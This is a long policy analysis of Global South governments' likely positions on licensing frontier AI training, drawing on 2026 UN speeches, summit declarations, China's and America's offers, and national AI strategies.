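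Singapore and the two Gulf states have somewhat more at stake. To verify compliance, an institution would need to know what happens inside large data centres, including those that companies run outside their home countries. States that earn money from hosting these data centres would have to deal with inspectors and might lose customers. The UAE also has its own AI developers. These three signatures are therefore better evidence than Kenya's of willingness to accept limits, but the governments endorsed only exploring an institution and can still object to any particular design.

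Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his reasons on Facebook. He said he wanted to use AI for the benefit of Singaporeans, but its risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation. Any small country could make the same argument. It cannot regulate a laboratory in California, but it would suffer if a model from that laboratory broke into its hospitals' or banks' computer systems. International limits on frontier developers would give it some control, which it now lacks.

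Not signing is harder to interpret. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch, and they are very unlikely to have had the same reason. Finland and Norway may have begun with the governments they work with most, which would explain why 11 of the 20 countries are European. Jahangir and Hendrix note that India signed the Partners for Multilateralism declaration, a text on UN reform, with Australia, Canada, Kenya and the EU. So India wasn't avoiding joint texts with that group of countries in general. Its absence doesn't show whether it disliked this text, wanted changes or was waiting for others to go first.

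### Pakistan and the objection to gatekeeping

The speeches are more informative because each government chose its own words. Jahangir and Hendrix collected statements from 11 governments outside the Western AI powers and China, and Reuters also quoted the prime minister of Belize. Excluding Japan and South Korea leaves nine G77 members and Türkiye. Journalists pick out quotable lines, so the statements from these ten governments are probably more pointed than those from the rest of the 128.

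Of the ten, Pakistan addressed slowing down most directly. At a Security Council meeting on AI where Altman and Amodei also appeared, Dar said that Pakistan takes the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that slowing down must not let a small number of countries or companies control access to the technology.

"Gatekeeping" could mean several things in a licensing scheme. The licence holders might decide who else gets a licence, and keep newcomers out after the danger had passed. They might allow no newcomers but sell access to their models, then raise the price or cut off a country they had quarrelled with. Or an exporter might cite the scheme to refuse chips to a country that wanted them only for hospitals and universities. Dar's phrase about controlling access fits the last two at least as well as the first.

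The drafters of a scheme could respond to each concern. Published criteria and a panel with a majority of unlicensed states would help with admission. Long-term supply contracts, or open weights for models below the danger threshold, would help with access. An exemption for small chip orders would cover hospitals and universities. Pakistan would probably accept a scheme with most of these terms, because Dar began by taking the case for pacing seriously. But this is an inference from two sentences, and Pakistan's negotiators might ask for much more, or for something unrelated to AI.

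Supporters of licensing would point out that this objection applies to any limit on dangerous technology, since every limit restricts access for someone. If frontier training is as dangerous as the laboratory heads say, twenty licence holders are riskier than three. Pakistan's best reply would be that how many licences exist is a separate question from who controls them, and that unlicensed states could accept a very small number if they had a vote on it.

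### India, Nigeria and Argentina

India's external affairs minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, asserted "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. He was the only one of the ten to claim a right to build models, and his statement comes closer to the wish for a training licence than anything the G77 said jointly in 2026.

The claim is still ambiguous, because "its own models" could mean small models in Tamil and Bengali or frontier models. Jaishankar tied the right to each country's own "goals and priorities", which leaves the choice to the country. His position is mostly a demand for policy space, whatever India plans to build now. India would almost certainly reject a permanent list of licensed states that excluded it. It might accept thresholds well above its present models, with a clear route to qualify later.

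India's position is also unusual because it could supply AI to other countries. Jaishankar promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. India hosted the AI summit of February 2026 and funds a national compute programme, and its companies would like to sell in Africa and elsewhere in Asia. Its interest in keeping the top tier open to new entrants is therefore partly commercial, and countries that expect only to buy AI may not share it.

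Nigeria objected to the mood of the debate. Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He conceded that AI could be used to wage war, then listed its possible benefits for health care, education, agriculture, government and productivity. Requiring a licence for frontier training would still allow all of those uses, provided that licence holders kept selling their models or publishing some of them. Nigeria therefore has less reason to oppose a narrow scheme than Shettima's language suggests. Its government would find it awkward to endorse a scheme presented as protection against human extinction, but easier to endorse the same text if it came with money for clinics and schools.

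President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed government control of AI in principle. He said giving governments authority over AI innovation would give some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. Argentina would commit to no pre-emptive regulation, limited liability for companies that operate AI agents, and tax incentives.

Of all the positions taken that week, Milei's would be the hardest for a licensing scheme to accommodate. Subsidies, training or even a licence for Argentina would do little to win him over, because he objects to anyone having the power to issue licences. The light rules and low taxes he offers companies would also suit a developer that had failed to get a licence at home. To keep developers from moving to Argentina, licence holders could ask chip makers to refuse large orders from states outside the agreement, but Pakistan and the G77 complained about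 that kind of restriction.

### Votes, technology transfer and minerals

The other six governments quoted mostly wanted a say in the decisions or help with the technology. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye urged countries to move faster toward a UN convention on AI and called a common legal framework "long overdue", but he did not say what the convention should contain. His foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, had signed the Finland-Norway call the day before, so Türkiye went further toward binding rules than the other five.

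Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was more interested in how governments would write the rules. Since AI will affect every state, she said, it needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The next UN Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, would meet that standard in principle. The G20 would not, because Barbados has no seat there. Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek one set of global principles and standards. The Hiroshima AI Process, a code for generative AI that Japan and some other governments launched and that Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, recommended to the Assembly, would not meet Mottley's standard either. If the three or four states with frontier developers agreed a treaty among themselves and then invited others to sign, Barbados could object that it had no opportunity to shape it.

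John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, said AI could benefit knowledge and public services but, if poorly governed, could leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo), one of the world's poorest countries, had raised the same two concerns about technology and rules in the Security Council. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said there that developing countries could not be mere users of technology or recipients of standards. Outside the Council, its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the Dialogue and the proposed capacity-building fund, which the G77 had not named in July. She also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt.

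South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also linked AI to minerals. He said that Africa must have a stake in the rules for both developing and deploying AI, and he connected this to beneficiation, which means processing ore at home so that the country exports refined metal or finished parts and keeps more of the profit. Neither government threatened to withhold minerals. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but batteries use far more of it than computer chips do, so a cobalt embargo would be a poor way to influence AI companies. Linking minerals to AI makes more sense as part of a larger bargain. Licence holders could finance refineries in exchange for support for a treaty, and neither side would need to discuss who trains the models.

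Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, made the most conventional requests, asking for technology transfer, skills and affordable access to modern technology. He warned that today's digital divide could become an AI divide. Suminwa had similarly said that it must not become an "intelligence divide".

### Which governments might accept a licensing scheme

The table sorts the ten governments by the condition that would probably matter most to them if someone proposed reserving frontier training for a few licence holders. Everything in the second and third columns is inference, because none of the ten discussed such a scheme.

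| Government | Would probably accept | Would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | A small top tier with published criteria and secure access to models | Licence holders who choose their own successors or can cut off supply |
| India | High thresholds, review dates and a route to qualify | A fixed list of licensed states that leaves India out |
| Türkiye | A binding convention negotiated at the UN | A club agreement among frontier powers |
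| Barbados, Belize | Almost any content, if every state helps to draft it | A finished text offered for signature |
| South Africa | An international institution with African seats, plus investment in mineral processing | Rules that keep Africa as an exporter of ore |
| DR Congo, Bangladesh | A scheme with funding, training and technology transfer | Duties without money |
| Nigeria | A narrow scheme that leaves ordinary uses alone | A text built around catastrophic risk |
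| Argentina | Possibly nothing | Any power to license in advance |

Pakistan and India would both want the scheme to leave room for new entrants. Türkiye, Barbados, Belize and South Africa would care most about who writes and runs it, and DR Congo and Bangladesh about what comes with it. Nigeria and Argentina fit none of these groups. Nigeria might come to support the scheme if its drafters justified it differently, but Argentina probably would not.

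South Africa could almost as easily be grouped with DR Congo and Bangladesh, since Lamola raised minerals as well as rules. Kenya is missing from the table because its only recorded position is its signature. The UAE is hard to place in any group. It endorsed more oversight and has money and developers, so it might support a licensing scheme because it expected to get a licence.

At least six of the ten would therefore probably want, in return for their consent, something that licence holders could supply without giving up their licences. India is the main exception. It has over a sixth of the world's people and enough engineers to make a credible attempt at building frontier AI in the future. A treaty that satisfied the other nine but that India did not join would leave out the developing country, other than China, most likely to need a licence.

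### Optimism and concern in the same speeches

In Policy Brief 163, *Why is the Global South optimistic about Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Danish, the South Centre programme officer, compared a wider set of statements that Global South and Global North countries made in the same week, 22 to 28 September. According to the summary on the South Centre's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, he found that claims about existential risk had made people more nervous about AI, but not uniformly. Governments in the Global South remained much more positive about what AI could do for development, and they put forward their own priorities of fairer access, a fair share of the benefits, finance and capacity-building.

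Reuters, covering the same week, instead reported mounting concern among leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America after the safety breaches. Both accounts can be right, since the concerns Reuters quotes are mostly about inequality and dependence. Briceño expressed both optimism and concern in one speech. Neither account shows that developing countries reject limits on frontier training. A health minister can look forward to AI that reads X-rays and still want the most powerful models tested before release.

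The World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly closed gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund's July estimate for sub-Saharan Africa was much lower, at about 4% of extra output over the next decade under the right circumstances, or roughly 0.4% a year. Both forecasts depend on conditions such as electricity and skills, which governments can work on without training a frontier model. Finance ministers who believe either forecast therefore have much more reason to fear restrictions on using AI than restrictions on training it.

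In November 2025 the South Centre advised a UN expert body on the right to development that the world needs a legally binding baseline on human rights, with flexible national rules above it that preserve policy space for local innovation. This approach resembles a tiered licensing scheme, but the advice concerned companies' accountability for harm and did not address who may train which models.

### October to December

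Scientists and company heads kept pressing for limits after the high-level week. On 13 October, around 400 researchers from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to initially isolate advanced models from outside networks (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). The same report includes one European and one American official position from the preceding days.

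Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the bloc's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Less than three weeks earlier, her own president had signed a call for UN members to explore a new institution. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since a European law cannot bind Chinese companies that sell nothing in Europe. Still, they show that signing such a call commits a government to little, and there is no reason to think Kenya or South Africa took it more literally than the EU did.

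The American step is more relevant to gatekeeping. The Trump administration lifted its block on US laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, early access to new ones. Britain is a close ally with an established institute, yet its evaluators had depended on US permission. The Finland-Norway signatories want trusted evaluation for countries in every region, but an evaluator in Kenya would need the same permission and have much less to offer in return.

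On 30 November Amodei went further than he had in September, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He asked Congress to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, and to stop developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones. Anthropic would also delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

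In the same essay, Amodei supported three bills to tighten American export controls, including closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Combining a pause under American law with stricter chip export controls is close to what Dar had described two months earlier. The United States would decide when frontier AI development advances and have more say over who gets the hardware.

As supporters of the plan could point out, a pause would fall first on American companies and so narrow the gap for a developer a few months behind. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial for that reason. A pause would do nothing for a state with no developer. Such a state would notice the export rules first, particularly if the new tracking slowed its orders for ordinary data centres. An international institution that verified compliance, such as the one that Kenya and South Africa agreed to explore, would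 need much the same information about where chips are, but those two governments would have a vote on how the institution used it.

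## What summits and blocs have declared, and what the leading powers offer

Ten weeks before Mohammad Ishaq Dar warned about gatekeeping in New York, he signed Pakistan up to a new international body that China had proposed. Senior officials from Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos signed at the same ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Pakistan's two acts are consistent, because a government that fears American gatekeepers has good reason to stay close to China, the other main supplier.

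A speech is better evidence of what a government wants than a summit declaration, because the host usually drafts the declaration and other governments can only amend it or decline to sign. Signing shows what a government would accept, which may differ from what it wanted.

### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and the first in the Global South. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the final text appeared a day late, with 88 endorsers, including the United States and China. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92: 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

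Only about 40 of the 90 states that endorsed the declaration belong to the G77, and they are less than a third of its members. Twelve of Africa's 54 countries endorsed it, but Nigeria and South Africa did not. Of the ten governments whose September speeches on AI drew the most attention, only India and Bangladesh had endorsed it. Some of the others may not have sent anyone senior enough to sign. Still, rich countries make up a large share of the endorsers, so the declaration is weak evidence of what the Global South as a whole wants.

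The declaration's wording was ready before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the adopted text but leaves the number of countries blank. The delay at the end was therefore probably about who would sign.

At the leaders' session on 19 February, the host, Prime Minister Narendra Modi, made three suggestions, according to the machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). The first was a framework for AI training data that respects "data sovereignty". The terms "data", "compute" and "United Nations" do not appear in the declaration. Governments instead recognised the importance of affordable "AI resources" that would let all countries "develop, adopt and deploy AI".

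The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The governments also "took note" of a separate Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which deals with access to basic AI resources. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The Carnegie Endowment therefore overstates what the signatories did when it describes the Charter as a collective commitment adopted in the declaration.

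### Three texts compared on the six aims

The table compares the declaration with two other texts. One is the statement on AI governance that the leaders of BRICS, a bloc of eleven emerging economies including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, signed in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The other is the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), from the meeting China held in Shanghai the day after the signing ceremony. As a chair's statement, it commits only the host.

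| Aim | BRICS, Rio (July 2025) | New Delhi (February 2026) | Shanghai (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Fair access to AI technologies, whatever a country's wealth | Affordable "AI resources" and more research infrastructure | Large computing clusters where renewable energy is plentiful |
| Data | Secure and equitable access for developing countries; fair payment for protected works | Not mentioned | Property rights in data; secure and orderly flows |
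| Local capacity | A priority for development banks | Training for workers and officials; AI literacy | Help based on developing countries' "real needs" |
| Affordable model access | Open-source development | Open-source applications "where appropriate" | Open-source communities, with protection for intellectual property |
| Share in frontier development | A right to develop AI research capacity; technological autonomy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; leading companies should develop AI "with prudence" |
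| Say in the rules | The UN as the central forum | Not mentioned | The UN in a central role; "equal rights, opportunities and rules" |

The BRICS text comes closest to supporting developing countries' wish to build their own AI. In a passage quoted by ITWeb Africa, BRICS leaders supported the right of all countries to "develop capacities in AI research" and to foster technological autonomy. A university laboratory would be enough to meet the research goal, but the reference to autonomy is broad enough for India or Brazil to cite against a treaty that barred them from the top tier of AI development. China and Russia have already signed the BRICS text.

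The New Delhi text is the weakest on data and on who makes the rules, the two aims on which the other texts are most specific, most likely because the United States signed it. The United States opposes a UN role in governing AI, and its companies would have to pay for any new rights over training data. The BRICS leaders did not need American agreement. In the version of their text published by BRICS Brasil, they asked for safeguards against "exploitative data extraction" and for international technology transfer.

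### How the host shapes the text

Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie collection on the Indian summit, trace how the focus of the AI summits shifted. The 2023 Bletchley Park summit was about catastrophic risks from frontier systems, and Seoul in 2024 added a network of safety institutes and voluntary promises by companies. Paris in 2025 brought in the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. The New Delhi summit was about the spread and use of AI for development.

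The Paris and New Delhi summits were a year apart and shared many participants, but each produced a text that suited its host. France wanted an alternative to American companies, one that Europeans could help run. A smaller group of countries at its summit signed a charter on AI in the public interest, which the blog ozardiplo (2025) reproduces. The signatories promised "structured access" to datasets, models and compute, along with tools for independent auditing, and set a deadline of 30 June 2025 for identifying what each would contribute. The main Paris statement covered inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

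India has spent a decade building digital public infrastructure, shared systems such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and the UPI payment network, and it wants other countries to adopt the approach. The New Delhi texts repeatedly mention platforms, repositories and "commons". Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) summarises a summit session at which the Indian official Saurabh Garg presented MAITRI, a proposed platform that would share compute, data and models as public goods. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* (2026) reports an op-ed in which two officials of India's AI programme argued that such access would turn "AI takers" into "AI makers". They seem to have meant countries that build useful systems on shared resources, since sharing compute among dozens of countries would leave none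 of them with enough to train a frontier model.

The United States and the United Kingdom both signed in New Delhi. India got the wider endorsement partly by putting the specific material into side documents that no country had to accept. The signatures do not amount to agreement that compute should be shared, because the sentence the countries endorsed is much vaguer than that.

Under India's chairmanship, BRICS leaders adopted a New Delhi Declaration on 12 September 2026, separate from the February declaration of the same name. Its main sentence on AI, which Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes in full, covers accessible AI resources, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, and economic growth and social good. These are five of the seven themes of India's February summit, in very similar words. The leaders also called for a "sovereign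 and self-reliant digital ecosystem" and promised to carry out the 2025 statement. The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) notes that they congratulated India on its summit and acknowledged China's conference.

### Whether money followed

In the Rio statement, the BRICS leaders asked multilateral development banks to prioritize AI capacity-building in emerging markets, according to TechAfrica News' *A Seat at the Table* (2025). That is a request to other institutions, although BRICS has its own development bank. The September 2026 declaration suggested a BRICS Startup Innovation Fund, which Abrar (2026), in *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda*, describes as still conceptual.

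The New Delhi summit attracted $200 billion in investment, according to a Fortune headline, but mostly for projects in India. The summit's declaration contains no sum. According to the South Centre, frontier companies promised at the summit to improve understanding of how people use AI in practice and to strengthen the testing of models in many languages and cultures. Better testing in Hausa or Khmer would be useful and would cost the companies little, but neither promise concerns price or continuity of access.

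African governments have proposed the largest sum, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic sources. The proposal is part of the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which most of them backed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, a year after the African Union adopted its continental strategy. The declaration also covers training, data and shared African computing infrastructure. The fund would be at least twenty times what Guterres has asked for on behalf of the whole developing world. It is a target with no contributions attached, so it reflects how much African governments think they need, and perhaps how much they hope private investors will provide. The sum would pay for dozens of frontier training runs at the price forecast for 2027, but the signatories wanted it for infrastructure, companies and skills across more than fifty countries.

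### What Brazilian officials said afterwards

Brazil did not treat the New Delhi summit as a substitute for the UN. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told leaders there that Brazil had taken part in China's initiative for a new organisation, and that it talked to the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7. He said none of these forums could replace the universality of the United Nations. He also complained that a few conglomerates take the data of Brazil's citizens, companies and public bodies without generating an equivalent return in the country.

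Some weeks later, two of his officials reviewed the summit at a webinar that the Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South* (2026) summarises. Beatriz Vasconcellos, deputy secretary for digital transformation in the presidency, thought the summit had shown how geopolitical AI had become. She divided AI sovereignty for Brazil into four parts: data, operations, technology and governance. Luanna Roncaratti, deputy secretary for digital government, spoke mostly about organising the federal government's data so that AI systems can use it. She also wanted wider AI literacy and described a method for assessing the impact of AI in public services.

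These are the concerns of people who have to make AI work inside ministries. Another speaker, Robyn Scott of the government-learning company Apolitical, said that only about 26% of the officials who implement such projects report understanding their government's ethical rules for AI. "Technological sovereignty" could include a Brazilian frontier model, but in the Dialogue's account neither official proposed one. Both work on digital services, and a science or defence ministry could have answered differently.

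### What China offers

The body that Dar joined is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, relying on Reuters, adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela to the countries China's foreign ministry named, and reports ten African founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice by a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. These eight bring the total to 37.

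Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops beneficially, safely and fairly. In the chair's statement, China said WAICO would help Global South countries speed up their AI development and strengthen their capacity in "innovation, application and governance". Any country may join. The ministry's announcement contains no budget, voting rules or duties for members, which would determine how much influence a member has.

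China runs a smaller programme at the UN, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, in partnership with Zambia. In May, China's UN ambassador reviewed its first two years in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026). He counted four open meetings and three workshops in China, which nearly 200 representatives attended. Spread across the G77, that is between one and two people per country. He said AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", and supported open-source technology and cooperation on computing power, data and talent.

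Another channel is a network of capacity-building centres that opened in Geneva with nearly 30 members in 19 countries, probably the UN-supported network that Guterres mentioned there. Institutions from Brazil, Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and the African Union were among those that signed its cooperation framework. According to the Fudan Development Institute's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, the Fudan centre led the core preparations, including plans for the interim secretariat and the draft operating rules. Small ministries often accept procedures that others have written, so this work may bring China more lasting influence than a speech about equality.

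China's appeal nonetheless centres on equality. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. The Shanghai statement uses the looser phrase "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries". Both wordings, like the "equal opportunities" clause of the 2024 UN resolution, are arguments against a fixed list of licensed states, even though China would almost certainly be on it. China does not oppose tiers as such, since it also suggested in Shanghai that governments "explore tiered and category-based management" of AI risks. It could still pursue its commercial interest in offering cheap or free models abroad under either version.

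### What the United States offers

The American offer is mostly commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under it, groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care and farming. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomacy.

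For a health ministry that wants a working system soon, such a package may be worth more than a seat in Shanghai. It supplies compute and models together, two of the six aims. But it does little to give the country a say in the rules, and it leaves the country exposed to changes in American policy or prices. Under the order, the programme is meant to extend American leadership in AI and reduce dependence on technology from adversaries. The more American systems a country buys, the harder it will be to switch to Chinese ones.

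The United States also leads Pax Silica, an alliance on supply chains for chips, minerals and energy that it launched in December 2025. India joined during the week of the New Delhi summit. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) describes Pax Silica as a stark version of an old bargain, in which Global South countries offer resources, land and access to their populations to help others scale up AI. An Indian official could answer that India brings engineers and a large market, and gets chips and investment in return. The criticism applies better to a country that can offer only ore and has much less domestic industry to benefit from the chips.

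### What joining shows

A state may join one of these bodies to get something, to influence the rules or to avoid depending on one power. Its signature doesn't show which, but the signatory's job offers a small clue. Togo sent its minister for digital transformation to sign the WAICO agreement and Kazakhstan its minister for AI, which suggests an interest in projects. Russia sent a political official, a deputy chief of staff from the president's office. Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed through their ambassadors in Beijing, which takes a government almost no effort.

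Russia, Cuba and Iran are under heavy American sanctions and could not take up the American offer, so their joining WAICO is little evidence of which offer they prefer. The choices of countries that could accept either offer are better evidence, and many of those countries take part in several arrangements at once. Of the 18 governments besides China's that the announcements name as WAICO signatories, eight had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration alongside the United States.

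| Government | New Delhi Declaration | BRICS | Named as a WAICO signatory | Finland-Norway call, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | yes | member | yes | no |
| India | yes (host) | member | no | no |
| Indonesia | yes | member | yes | no |
| Kazakhstan | yes | partner | yes | yes |
| Pakistan | no | no | yes | no |
| United Arab Emirates | yes | member | no | yes |

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of a government that refuses to choose sides. Its president attended the Shanghai conference in July, and two months later the country backed a mostly European call for mandatory testing of frontier models. The UAE and India belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica. Rivalries between neighbours explain some of the absences. Pakistan is not among the signatories of the declaration from the summit India hosted, and neither China nor Reuters named India among the first signatories of a Chinese-led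 body.

Dealing with both China and the United States makes sense for a state that mainly wants chips, models, skills training and money, because it benefits from having two competing suppliers. A state that wanted above all to train frontier models would gain much less, because neither country offers that. China proposes workshops, open-source cooperation and a seat in an organisation, while the United States sells finished systems. Both may have judged correctly what developing countries want, but they would probably make much the same offers to a government that privately wanted a frontier laboratory, since neither has any reason to help create a competitor.

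None of these arrangements has yet forced a country to give anything up. If the United States made its export packages conditional on leaving Chinese-led bodies, or China made WAICO's help conditional on using Chinese models, governments that deal with both would have to decide whether access or influence matters more. WAICO's members could also use its meetings to ask China whether an equal right to develop AI would survive a treaty that gave China a licence and refused one to Indonesia, a question China has not had to answer there.

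## What national AI strategies put first

A government can publish a national AI strategy without any other state's consent, so the strategy is better evidence of its priorities than a summit text that the host drafted. Strategies usually cover more topics than summit texts, and some include targets and budgets.

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states and territories for nationwide documents devoted only to AI, excluding digital plans with a chapter on it. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had such a strategy and 30 were writing one. Belize and DR Congo were in neither group, although both spoke at the UN in September 2026 about depending on technology and rules from elsewhere. Strategies are therefore poor evidence about the priorities of the states with the fewest officials to write them.

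### Development and safety in African strategies

Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union (AU) made between 2023 and 2026. It also examines the national strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024).

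The researchers read every document in full and graded the strategies on four dimensions. Tone could be enthusiastic, instrumental (AI is a useful tool that needs managing) or cautious. Development emphasis measured how much a government presented AI as a driver of economic change and better public services. Safety measured how prominently a strategy featured risks and rules to control them. Framework depth measured how specific a government was about who would carry out, monitor and enforce the plan.

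Development emphasis came out high in all fourteen strategies. Attention to safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Governments that discussed safety focused mostly on harms that already occur, such as disinformation, breaches of privacy, biased algorithms, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these proximate risks. They found little in either set of documents about what they call structural risks, such as the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the erosion of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

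A licensing scheme for training frontier AI models would mainly address structural risks. A government that left those risks out of its plans is unlikely to want the scheme for that purpose, and would probably judge it by its side effects on the services and industries it did plan for.

The finding depends partly on how Iluobe and Selvan sorted the risks. In its strategy, Kenya treats data colonialism (foreign companies extracting data and keeping the profit) and the power of large platforms as problems for government. Iluobe and Selvan cite these as examples of proximate concerns, but both are also about who holds power over technology. Under a broader definition of concentrated power, Kenya already worries about it, though among companies that sell to Kenyans rather than those racing to build superintelligence.

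Leaders generally emphasized AI safety less in speeches than their ministries did in national strategies. Ethiopia's strategy was graded medium-high for safety, but its speeches were graded low. Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda also got lower grades for their speeches than for their strategies, though South Africa got a higher one. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Perhaps politicians leave out the risks when they want to attract investors. Outside advisers may also have more influence on a strategy than on a speech.

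Iluobe and Selvan consider whether safety is a luxury good that governments fund only after clinics and electricity. They think this explains part of the pattern, but object that disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already hurting African countries. They also want governments to take structural risks more seriously, so a "low" grade partly reflects their own view of how much attention is enough.

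Two of the four dimensions barely separate the strategies. All fourteen got the top grade for development, and all but Mauritania's got "substantive" for framework depth. Grades this uniform cannot show which aim comes first. The development grade also doesn't show what a government means by the word, which a minister could use to justify buying chips, training teachers or building a frontier laboratory.

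A state may also be unable to carry out a detailed plan. In April 2026 South Africa released a draft AI policy that proposed a national council, an ethics committee, a regulator, an ombudsman, a safety institute and an insurance superfund. It soon withdrew the draft, which turned out to contain citations that an AI system had invented, as Cai and Guan recount in *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), a report from Fudan University. They also doubt that South Africa had the money, staff or technology to run all those bodies.

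Iluobe and Selvan also warn that strategies often contain aspirations beyond what a government can soon do, though they note that their sample is small and leaves out some material because of language. Progress is difficult to check as well. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) found that only nine of the countries it compared had strategies that used indicators or promised to define some.

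### A wider sample with the same priorities

Faveri and Bhasin compared national AI strategies from every region. They kept the 74 they could open and read in English, including updated editions. They listed goals, approaches and principles, then recorded whether each appeared in each strategy, along with the passage that supported the decision.

| Element | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
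| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

These counts match Iluobe and Selvan's finding that economic aims come well ahead of protection. Ethics appears in 68 of the 74 strategies, but Faveri and Bhasin recorded only whether a topic was present, so a sentence on privacy counted as much as a chapter. That may be why their result seems to disagree with that of Iluobe and Selvan, who gave six of their fourteen strategies a low grade for safety. Faveri and Bhasin suspect some governments of "ethics washing", or using ethical language without making commitments to match.

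The sample extends well beyond Africa and includes Bangladesh and Jamaica, but it covers little of Latin America. Faveri and Bhasin excluded eleven strategies because of their language, and their appendix marks those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay as Spanish texts.

Faveri and Bhasin's count of 59 governments that wanted to become AI leaders includes strategies that mentioned innovation, sustainability, responsible AI or regional leadership, so not all 59 were aiming for the frontier. Kenya, for instance, wants to be Africa's leading AI hub. Faveri and Bhasin's list has no entry for access to compute or for training a country's own models, though they suggest adding compute in later work.

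Another limitation is that 51 of the 74 strategies date from 2022 or earlier, when few officials had heard of ChatGPT, so their drafters could hardly have taken a position on rationing the training of frontier models. Faveri and Bhasin observe that governments now revising their plans give more weight to compute, safety and data under national control.

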